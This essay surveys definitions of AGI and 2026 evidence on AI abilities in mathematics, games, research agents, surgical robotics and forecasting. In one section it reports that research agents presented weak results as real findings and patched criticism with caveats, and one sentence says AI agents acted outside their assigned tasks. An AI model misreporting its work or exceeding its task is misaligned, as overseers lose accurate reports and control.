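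OpenAI supplied a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, for about 42 per cent of the main results. The day after publication, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half of the results were published without full verification. Mathematicians had barely started checking the 722 papers, so the three withdrawals are not yet evidence of a low error rate. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*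 (2026).

It is also unclear how much people helped with the most famous claims. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results came from one fixed procedure. It lists two exceptions, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture and a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, and notes that people edited the second for readability. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that a model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had obtained their data and used their ideas, which the company denied.

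Bensinger's standard covers all the work in a field, and mathematicians choose questions, explain their answers and credit earlier work as well as finding proofs. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in the October release were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that the model had probably generated them itself. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on this point. If the mathematicians are right, the model is choosing questions, a part of the job that FrontierMath does not test.

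Its explanations are less impressive. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told the magazine that some of the texts were AI slop he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. In August OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without properly citing them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the October papers he looked at gave better credit.

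No human mathematician could make progress on hundreds of problems in so many fields, so AI has probably passed people at finding proofs, even if many of its proofs fail. It has not clearly matched them at the rest of a mathematician's job. Soares would have to say either that AGI is now very close or that excellent theorem proving was a weaker sign of it than he thought. The evidence from outside mathematics favours the second answer, though not decisively.

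### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

The ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small computer games without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. It gives a model nothing like the centuries of written mathematics that a theorem prover starts with. People can solve all of the games, but the best model scored about 0.5 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released it in March 2026.

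In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports two scores that GPT-6 Astra got on the same day in September. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between a model and the game, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during the game. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models because it tests them all in the same way. The higher figure is a better guide to what a complete system can do.

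The gap between the scores suggests that Astra could already work out most of the games but had trouble keeping track of what it had learned. Henry Molaison, similarly, could reason well but formed hardly any new memories. Learning unfamiliar rules is close to what Yudkowsky means by general intelligence, and it is hard to explain as recall of training data.

Still, the games take place on small grids and allow only a few moves. Bensinger's engineer has to decide whether to treat a lunar lander as a single point or think about the netting in its cabin. The games' designers have already made most decisions of this kind.

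### Research that nobody has finished

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left those decisions to the AI. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model access, computing time for experiments and access to the open web. Those researchers then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

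Both papers failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed directions much like the human researchers' own. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Each agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half its money unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.

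Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but developers have released stronger models since.

The test is useful because it rules out the lack of a body as the reason the agents failed. They ran every experiment on a computer and were good at operating it. They lacked judgement about which evidence would settle a question and when to start again. Matching good scientists across a whole field regularly requires that judgement, and the agents' lack of it is the main reason to doubt that an AI has reached Bensinger's second marker.

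### Surgery

Surgical robots are far from meeting Bensinger's other marker. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that surgeons still control operations in hospitals. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, most commercial surgical robots have no autonomy. The robots that do act autonomously are in laboratories, working on animals or dead tissue.

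The best known example is SRT-H, a surgical system that Ji Woong Kim and colleagues built from two neural networks. One processes the camera images every three seconds and outputs the next step in words, and the other turns those words into movements of the robot's arms. Finn (2025) reports in *SRT-H* that the system succeeded on all eight of the pig gallbladders it worked on, without human intervention during the steps.

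The eight successes cover only part of an operation. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the robot performed 17 steps of clipping and cutting on organs removed from animals, which do not bleed or move with breathing. People loaded new clips and changed the tools. The robot corrected its own mistakes but was about 41 per cent slower than an expert surgeon. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset for the same phase of the operation, contains more than 18,000 demonstrations. Collecting that many for every phase of every operation would be a huge job, though fewer might be needed if skill at one carried over to others.

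Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) moved on to living animals in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. They recorded a surgeon's instruments during 849 demonstrations on four rabbits, trained a robot on the recordings, and tested it on removing the appendix from four other rabbits. It succeeded in three. In the fourth, a safety system stopped an awkwardly placed arm before the robot could begin, and a surgeon finished the operation by hand. All four rabbits survived.

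The robot's movements were good enough to cut out an appendix, and it was in control for between 15 and 34 seconds in each successful operation. A surgeon placed the instruments beforehand and pressed a key to tell the robot which stage it had reached. The robot was supposed to recognise the stages itself from the camera images, but its answers matched the surgeon's only about a quarter of the time.

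The team also fine-tuned a general model for medical robots on the task and compared it with its specialised program in a simulator. The general model never closed its instrument on tissue, while the specialised program completed the whole approach without a safety violation in 13 of 16 attempts. Bensinger predicted that people would build a general reasoner able to do surgery before they built a narrow one. So far the narrow programs are ahead, although none is close to performing the operation he named.

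But much of the specialised program's success came from general visual training. When the team replaced its vision component with one trained on ordinary images, dangerous errors fell from 88 per cent of attempts to 6 per cent. A component trained on surgical video gave no further benefit.

Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026), in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, had a surgeon rather than an AI system control a cheap, general-purpose humanoid robot from a console. The robot held standard types of instruments and removed the gallbladders of two live pigs. The surgeon operated it for 56 minutes in the first case and 32 in the second. Staff had to reposition or recalibrate the robot several times, human assistants held the camera and the tissue, and a surgeon applied the clips without the robot. There was some minor bleeding and spilled bile in the second pig.

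This is good evidence that robot bodies are no longer the main obstacle to simple operations, but heart surgery leaves less room for error. When Liang and colleagues told the robot to trace a circle 8 centimetres across, the instrument's tip strayed by about a centimetre. A surgeon watching the screen can correct for that, but a program would be dangerous if it could not.

| Test | Patient or tissue | Result | What people did |
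|---|---|---|---|
| SRT-H (Finn) | 8 removed pig gallbladders | 8 of 8 | Loaded clips and changed tools |
| Yee and colleagues | 4 live rabbits | 3 of 4 | Placed the instruments and signalled each stage |
| Liang and colleagues | 2 live pigs | 2 of 2 | Made every decision and steered every movement |

Open surgery, the kind Bensinger had in mind, is at an even earlier stage. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) presents itself as the first systematic evaluation of whether general-purpose learning methods can produce a robot assistant for it. The robot's task was to follow the surgeon's thread during stitching. Even a straight cut is difficult for a robot. In *ProCut* (2026), a robot succeeded in half its attempts to make cuts about 5 centimetres long in chicken skin, after a person had drawn the line and stretched the skin.

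### Homes, laboratories and Mars

In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a wheeled robot, running a model called π0.5, in homes it had never seen. It put dishes in the sink and tidied bedrooms, but it often made mistakes. It did better in new homes as the number of homes it had trained in increased, and after about 100 it did nearly as well in an unfamiliar home as a robot that had trained there. That is what one would expect if the robot's main limitation had been a lack of data, but it had still learned only a small set of chores.

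In automated laboratories, the robots have sometimes been more reliable than the software that interprets their results. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, mixed and heated powders for 17 days in 2023, and its developers first reported that it had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted. Chemists who re-examined the data concluded that it had discovered no new materials. The robots handled the powders competently, but the software misread the X-ray patterns that show what a powder contains.

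OpenAI reported a more convincing result in February 2026. Its GPT-5 model designed experiments for an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing one protein by 40 per cent. People chose the problem, loaded the chemicals and improved some of the procedures. Each experiment gave the model a clear number to improve.

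The clearest case of an AI planning movement for another machine comes from spaceflight. In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover made two drives on Mars, of 210 and 246 metres, along routes that Anthropic's Claude had planned from orbital images. NASA's engineers checked the plans in a simulator and made small changes before sending them. The rover's own software steered it between the points on the route. Claude did not need a body to plan the routes, but choosing a path for an existing vehicle is much easier than noticing that part of a spacecraft could stay in lunar orbit.

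In *LLMs for Engineering* (2025), Toby Simonds asked language models to design model rockets that would reach a chosen height or land on a target, and tested their designs in a simulator. The models knew a lot about rocketry but were poor at using the simulator's results to improve a design, and their performance levelled off below that of human experts. Simonds then trained a much smaller model on repeated attempts in the simulator, and it beat both the larger models and the experts.

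### Giving advice to people with hands

If an AI can reason about physical work but cannot do it, people who follow its advice should do that work better. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this on 153 people with very little laboratory experience. The participants spent eight weeks on tasks such as growing cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a virus, without being taught how. A randomly chosen half could use the best language models of mid-2025 as well as the web, and the others had only the web.

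Four of the 77 people with language models completed the central series of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The models seemed to help with growing cells, which 69 per cent of people managed with a model and 55 per cent without, though chance could just about explain the difference. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

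The benefit was far larger for work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), language models raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent.

The novices' difficulties seem to have come partly from their lack of manual skill and partly from the models' errors. Participants in both groups said that YouTube had helped them most, presumably because videos show physical techniques, such as how to hold a pipette, that text can only describe. But for the DNA task, the models also often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong chemicals. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, so a trial that used them could have a different result.

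### Separate abilities, missing bodies or missing feedback

Goldfeder and colleagues would say that these results are to be expected if abilities are separate. In their view, a machine can be better than any mathematician and still be unable to clear a table, in line with Moravec's paradox, because nothing connects the two abilities. The failure of the general medical model in the rabbit experiment supports this view. So does a smaller finding by Yee and colleagues that practice on dead rabbits gave their program almost no advantage on recordings of live ones once it had seen enough live examples. Skill may not carry over from geometry to housework if it hardly carries over from dead rabbits to live ones.

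Yudkowsky and Bensinger could reply that current systems reason generally but have had little chance to act. Developers can train a model on much of what people have written, but the program that operated on live rabbits had learned from 135 minutes of recordings. The robot that improved with each new home fits this explanation. So do the humanoid operations, in which an adequate body performed well under the control of a competent mind. In 2026 AI agents also repeatedly acted outside the tasks people had set them, as Yudkowsky's account of plans that cross domains would predict.

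But a lack of bodies cannot fully explain these failures. The research agents failed at work they could do entirely on a computer, and the surgical robot could cut but could not identify which stage of the operation it had reached. Both failures were closer to failures of reasoning than of movement.

The pattern may depend more on feedback than on whether a system has a body. A computer can check a proof, determine whether a move in a game worked, or simulate where a rocket will land, so developers can let a model try such tasks millions of times and reward success. Nobody can score a research plan that quickly or let a model practise on a million live patients. Simonds's rocket designer is the clearest example, because the same kind of model went from worse than experts to better once it could practise against a simulator. If this explanation is right, machines would master a physical science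 about as fast as people could build accurate simulators or automated experiments for it. That would be slower than Bensinger expects, but it would not require a new kind of intelligence.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could choose an experimental science that model developers have largely ignored, and give an AI a laboratory whose technicians carry out any safe instruction exactly but offer no advice. Scientists from a neighbouring field would get the same technicians, budget and unanswered questions. Judges would then compare the two sets of results without knowing which came from the AI.

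If the AI did as well as the scientists, it would have shown physical reasoning without physical control, and its trouble with housework would come from physical limitations and lack of practice. If it did badly, the lack of a body could not be the reason. The researchers could then repeat the test with several models that had seen equally little of the field but differed in their ability at other sciences. If the models that were better at other sciences also did better on this test, the sciences would seem to share an ability that current systems have only in part. If only more training in that field helped, the critics' view that these abilities are separate would look much stronger.

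Physical control needs a separate test, which could use the humanoid robot. Liang and colleagues found that 12 people with no medical training could use the robot to move rubber rings between pegs after about five minutes of getting used to its controls. An AI that had never trained on any robot could try the same task with the same camera view and practice time. The rings stay still, so the AI could take as long as it needed over each move. An AI that failed this test but matched the scientists in the laboratory might still be able to plan a Moon landing for people to carry out.

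## How the choice of definition changes forecasts and claims that AGI exists

People have forecast when AGI will arrive, and a few have announced that it already has. Both kinds of claim depend heavily on what counts as AGI.

### A video game and a model car

Metaculus, a website where people earn points for accurate forecasts, has one question about when developers will announce the first "weakly general AI system" and another about the first "general AI system". For each question, a single program has to meet four criteria. It must also be unified enough to explain its answers or report on its progress, which rules out a bundle of specialised programs like MIRI's imaginary Kludge AI.

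The criteria below for the weakly general system come from an older version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Those for the general system come from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies them for a betting market.

| | Weakly general AI system | General AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine |
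| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on exam-style questions in many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |
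| Who else can do it | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |

In July 2026 the median forecasts were August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. By 26 October, as forecasters responded to three months of AI news, these dates had moved about one year and two years earlier, to 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030. The forecasts for the two questions still differed by more than three years, even though both questions were on the same website and had similar numbers of forecasters, about 1,800 and 1,900.

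The title of the easier question now includes the word "weakly", which was missing from an older version. Anyone who quoted the older version's date at the time was therefore quoting a forecast for AGI without that qualification. The harder question has changed too. A March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* no longer includes the minimum of 75 per cent in each subject.

A weakly general system has to learn a video game, but nothing on the harder question's list tests learning, since the model car comes with instructions. Building the car also takes physical control, so part of the gap between the two dates probably reflects when forecasters expect machines to have that control.

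The median forecast on Metaculus also puts the first superintelligence 28.1 months after weak AGI. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for a system that can build the car. Adding medians this way is crude, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence. But the order could still be right, because a machine could outthink everyone before anybody showed that it could do fiddly work with small parts.

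The range around the date for weak AGI begins on 23 September 2026, a month before the copy of the site in which it appears. A past date can be correct because, if judges later decide that an existing system qualified, the question resolves to the day someone first described that system in public. Some forecasters may think a current model already meets the criteria, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

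People who agree on a definition can also disagree about the date. Bettors on Manifold, who use play money, have given an expected date of 2036 under the same criteria as the harder question. That date is an average, so a few very late guesses can raise it much more than they would raise a median.

### Every task and every occupation

Surveys of AI researchers show a much larger gap. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked when there will be a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation.

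Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the researchers' combined forecast for when AI could do every task was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the survey's forecast for every occupation as 2116. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the new forecasts as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

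| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap has nearly halved, but it is still hard to explain. A nurse's job consists of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is not clear what would be left for the nurse. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether the researchers really expect people to have such machines and then "sit on that for several generations". He also quotes the 2023 survey, which also treats the gap as puzzling.

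One possible explanation is that automating every occupation takes economic deployment as well as capability, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes it. Employers, regulators and customers could easily delay deployment for decades. But AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* treats both questions as being about when automation becomes feasible, which slow adoption would not delay.

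The researchers might instead think that an occupation is more than the sum of its tasks. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for a research paper but chose poor experiments and gave up on their main aims too early. Given such failures, someone could expect machines to master every task on a list long before they could hold down the job. This would be a real belief about AI, similar to the doubt that a collection of narrow skills ever amounts to general intelligence. But deciding what to do next is also a task, so a machine that was better at every task would be better at that too.

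Wording therefore probably explains most of the gap. Portfolio reports that the latest survey does not explain why the gap is so large, but suggests that the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute. Asking each researcher both questions side by side could reveal more. Anyone who gave two different dates could then name an occupation they expect to survive after machines have become better at every task.

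Until someone does this, quoting only one of the dates is misleading. AI Impacts recommends combining the answers into a range, with a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. The range shows the researchers' uncertainty better, but combining the answers assumes that both questions roughly measure the same event.

The answers in the new survey are also older than its publication date suggests, because the researchers gave them before GPT-5 existed. Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts found people to invite through academic conferences and a journal, where those companies now publish less.

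Estimates of danger depend just as much on the question. The researchers gave a median chance of 10 per cent, and an average of 18.3 per cent, that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their question did not mention AGI and set no deadline. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1 per cent. Their question covered a narrower outcome over a shorter time. They also had little incentive to predict extinction, because nobody would be left to award them points if they were right.

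### A 90th-percentile professional

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI scientists, economists, other specialists and "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. The survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, used a demanding definition of AGI, under which the AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants, but only half of all diplomats, would not qualify. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

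Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median estimate of the chance of this was 80 per cent, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50 per cent later, in the year by which the panel, assuming arrival before 2100, would give AGI a 62.5 per cent chance (0.5 ÷ 0.8). These figures are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers.

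The 80 per cent is also a forecast about opinion, because the institute asked how likely it was that most panellists would agree that AGI existed. The panel could be wrong or slow to agree. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, a post that presents the panel, the institute had to correct an earlier report that gave a 23 per cent probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would say that the world matched that scenario. If every expert were certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23 per cent, but no expert would think that a majority might choose it.

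The expert panel's median date for AGI is almost twenty years later than the Metaculus date for the first general AI system. The definitions may not account for the whole difference, because different people answered. Neither definition is stricter in every respect, since the panel's AGI would not have to handle physical objects, while the Metaculus system has to build a car but need not be good at any profession.

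### The argument that AGI is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a February 2026 *Nature* comment that AGI already exists. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do." They accept that there is no sharp threshold, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, but think people can recognise clear cases. For example, humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not, however good it is at arithmetic.

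They then remove requirements that no individual person could meet. As Johnson explains, in their view a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every subject, work as a human brain does or surpass human abilities. People cannot control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, but nobody takes this to show that people lack general intelligence.

For evidence, they rely on behaviour, because that is how people judge one another. They describe three levels:

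- At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it can win gold medals in academic olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues think the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would be too strict because very few humans reach it. They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too.

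They reject embodiment as a requirement because people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. The physicist Stephen Hawking acted on the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent. They reject autonomy for a similar reason. Language models do not set their own goals, but an oracle at Delphi that answered every question correctly would have been intelligent even though it spoke only when consulted.

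The *Nature* comment also says that slow learning does not matter, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. Chollet would disagree, and someone who uses his definition could accept every fact in the comment and still reject its conclusion.

### What the philosophers replied

The readers who replied on Daily Nous mostly disputed the standard rather than the models' abilities. Daniel Story found the argument about bodies inconsistent because Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but accuse anyone who counts human movement of being biased towards humans. He says an alien that spoke to us by radio might be intelligent, but by their definition it would lack general intelligence if it didn't have human abilities such as controlling a body.

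Will Conner thought that they had missed the main reason for requiring a body, which is that a system may need to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, whether or not it looks like a person. This is a better objection than the one about movement. Hawking's case shows that physical reasoning can survive the loss of physical control. But he had been moving around in the world for about 21 years when he learned of his illness, so his case does not show that a mind could learn to reason about the physical world without ever having acted in it.

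Conner also suggested that general intelligence might require the ability to form new goals in unfamiliar situations, and he found the reply about the oracle too short to rule this out. Whether he is right matters less to Bensinger's argument about extinction, which treats ability and goals in separate steps. An oracle with no goals of its own would still be dangerous if it could design any weapon and a person with goals used it.

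The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejected judging intelligence by behaviour. In principle, an enormous table listing a good reply to everything anyone might type would pass any written test, but only the people who filled it in would be intelligent. He argued that people are right to treat the same answer differently depending on whether a human or a computer produced it, just as a shopper who can usually identify fruit at a glance should look more carefully after learning that a nearby factory makes convincing fakes. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) similarly traces the claim in *Nature* to functionalism, a theory that identifies minds by what they do.

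Maudlin's table shows that good answers are not proof of intelligence. It is less of a problem for a definition based on learning, such as Goertzel and Legg's, which excludes the table because it contains only what its makers already knew. To distinguish a language model from such a table, someone could test the model on something new.

Chen and colleagues also set aside the objection that general intelligence does not exist even in humans, calling it coherent but "too disconnected from most AI discourse". The philosopher Kenny Easwaran singled out setting this objection aside as the important step. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the objection directly, calling human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities" and concluding that AI has reached it in one sense but not in another.

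The objection that general intelligence is not a natural category does not refute the claim about language models, which is only that they have general intelligence if humans do. But it limits what anyone can infer from that claim. If human intelligence is an assortment of separate abilities, a model may have acquired many of them without the ones that allow people to start a new science.

### Hassabis, Astra and a poll

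Demis Hassabis said in January 2026, weeks before the comment appeared, that AI systems were nowhere near AGI. He and Chen's group were judging the same generation of models, so they probably disagreed mainly about the standard. Johnson reports Chen and colleagues' complaint that industry leaders demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody demands of an individual person. A company that wants to sell a product has good reason to demand reliability. But revolutionary discoveries are close to what Yudkowsky wants to explain, though he looks for them in a species rather than in each of its members.

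The dispute returned in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, the test that uses games with unexplained rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had verified the near-perfect score, said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long criticised language models, disputed that Astra was AGI.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), published two months before Astra's release, gives a general reason for such caution. Existing tests do not cover everything general intelligence requires, so a higher score cannot show that a system has the untested abilities. This argument is right, but it applies to any score on any test, so people who use it should say which untested ability they have in mind.

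Astra did not persuade most researchers that AGI already exists, judging from a small poll by the news site Cybernews in early October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 23 of the 103 respondents (22.3 per cent) thought it did. Cybernews had defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person in a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks unlike those it was first trained on. More than half thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

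### One model and five definitions

Whether GPT-6 Astra is an AGI depends on the definition, and in most cases also on tests that nobody is known to have run.

| Definition | Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | They thought that earlier and weaker models already qualified. |
| General AI system (Metaculus) | Not shown | The question was still open in late October 2026, and nobody is known to have had Astra assemble the model car. |
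| OpenAI's charter | Not measured, but probably not | Nobody has compared Astra with people across most paid work, and robots are still poor at much of the physical part. |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not measured | They have published scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. |
| STEM-level AGI (Bensinger) | Not measured | Astra solves research-level mathematics problems, but nobody has tested it against scientists across the hard sciences. |

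Chen and colleagues require only expert performance in several fields, whereas Bensinger requires the machinery to reason about all the hard sciences. The first and last verdicts would therefore be compatible even if a test showed that Astra was not a STEM-level AGI.

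## What risk research gains and loses by using the term AGI

GPT-6 Astra is an AGI by Chen and colleagues' definition, but nobody has shown that it meets most of the others. This makes the term awkward for AI risk researchers, because a warning about AGI could refer to a product already on sale or a machine nobody has built. Some of them want to drop the term, but others think it names something that would be hard to discuss without it.

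### A word that worked better from a distance

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that the term has outlived its usefulness. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when AI programs could recognise postcodes or filter spam, every version of AGI was a long way off, so it hardly mattered which one a speaker meant. Now that AI has reached the range these ideas cover, using the term without specifying a version no longer conveys much.

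The vagueness matters because AI's abilities are uneven, so AI could meet some definitions of AGI years before others. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, a system would have met all the definitions at about the same time and the vagueness would have done little harm. Toner notes that in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was at least a decade away. She imagines three people who believe they are discussing the same thing, though one means OpenAI's o3 model with access to tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a human brain.

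In a discussion of Toner's essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked when humans first became able to design a rocket to the Moon. The usual answer is the 1960s, but someone could also say the Stone Age, when people already had the brains for it, or that humans still can't, because nobody could do it alone. The reader sees all three standards in arguments about whether a model is an AGI. The Stone Age answer should worry risk researchers most, because a model that seems harmless when tested alone might do far more once it has tools, records and other models to work with.

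Confusion over the term can make people who agree about the risks seem to disagree. Suppose two researchers both think there is a 20 per cent chance that by 2035 someone will build an AI capable of seizing power from humanity, and a 30 per cent chance that such an AI would then cause a catastrophe. They expect no other kind of AI to cause one. The first researcher uses "AGI" for any broadly capable chatbot, so AGI already exists, and its chance of leading to catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. The second uses "AGI" only for an AI that could seize power, so the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe once it is built is 30 per cent.

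Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, considers this one of the big reasons some people put the risk from AGI below 1 per cent and others above 99. It cannot be the only reason, since people also disagree about what goals such a machine would have.

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel worries that talk of AGI suggests a single threshold at which the risks suddenly become catastrophic. He often prefers phrases such as "risks from increasingly advanced AI systems". If the danger grows gradually, people who plan to act when AGI arrives may act too late. Milan, in *AGI considered harmful*, complains that it has become normal to call AGI poorly specified and then forecast when it will arrive.

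### Six traps for researchers

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that prevent researchers from choosing good goals. They argue that talk of AGI makes all of them worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and wrongly assume that they want the same thing.
- Supercharging bad science: vague concepts lead to badly designed experiments and to claims that no result could refute.
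- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat a political or ethical choice as a purely technical one.
- Goal lottery: luck or financial incentives lead the field to adopt goals that have little merit.
- Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do.
- Normalised exclusion: affected communities and experts from other fields get no say in what researchers aim for.

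The paper discusses AGI as a goal, whereas risk researchers mostly treat it as a hazard. For them, the most important of the traps is probably the illusion of consensus. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. By that standard, a very successful advertising program could be an AGI, while a program that designed a deadly virus would not be one unless it could also make enough money. A company's promise to take some precaution "before AGI" would offer little protection if the company defined AGI this way.

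The term AGI can also make claims about risk untestable, because someone who says that AGI is dangerous can dismiss every harmless system as not really AGI. Risk researchers can avoid this by describing the kind of system they consider dangerous before anyone builds it, in enough detail for other people to recognise it.

Generality debt makes safety testing harder, because engineers usually test a product under its normal operating conditions, and a system advertised for every purpose has none. Excluding experts from other fields can also distort estimates of risk. For example, whether an AI could help a beginner make a virus depends partly on how hard the laboratory work is, which virologists know much more about than programmers do.

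The presumption of value-neutrality matters when researchers decide which outcomes count as catastrophes, though people can agree that extinction would be one without settling their other differences. The goal lottery bears more on why companies are trying to build AGI than on whether it would be dangerous. But if they pursue generality partly because the word "AGI" made it a prized goal, persuading them to pursue something else could reduce the risk.

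Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many of them and involve more people in choosing them. They consider the reply that a better definition of AGI would be enough, and they accept that Morris and colleagues, who proposed Google DeepMind's scale, avoided the illusion of consensus. They still think the word's cultural associations would undermine any careful definition, because interested parties use utopian or dystopian stories about AGI to demand money and power. This accusation could be made against people who warn about AGI as well as those who sell it.

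In a footnote, they acknowledge that a strong consensus on one goal may be crucial when people have to act together, as on climate change. Preventing an AI catastrophe may be another such case, since governments could hardly agree not to build something they had no name for.

### The case for keeping it

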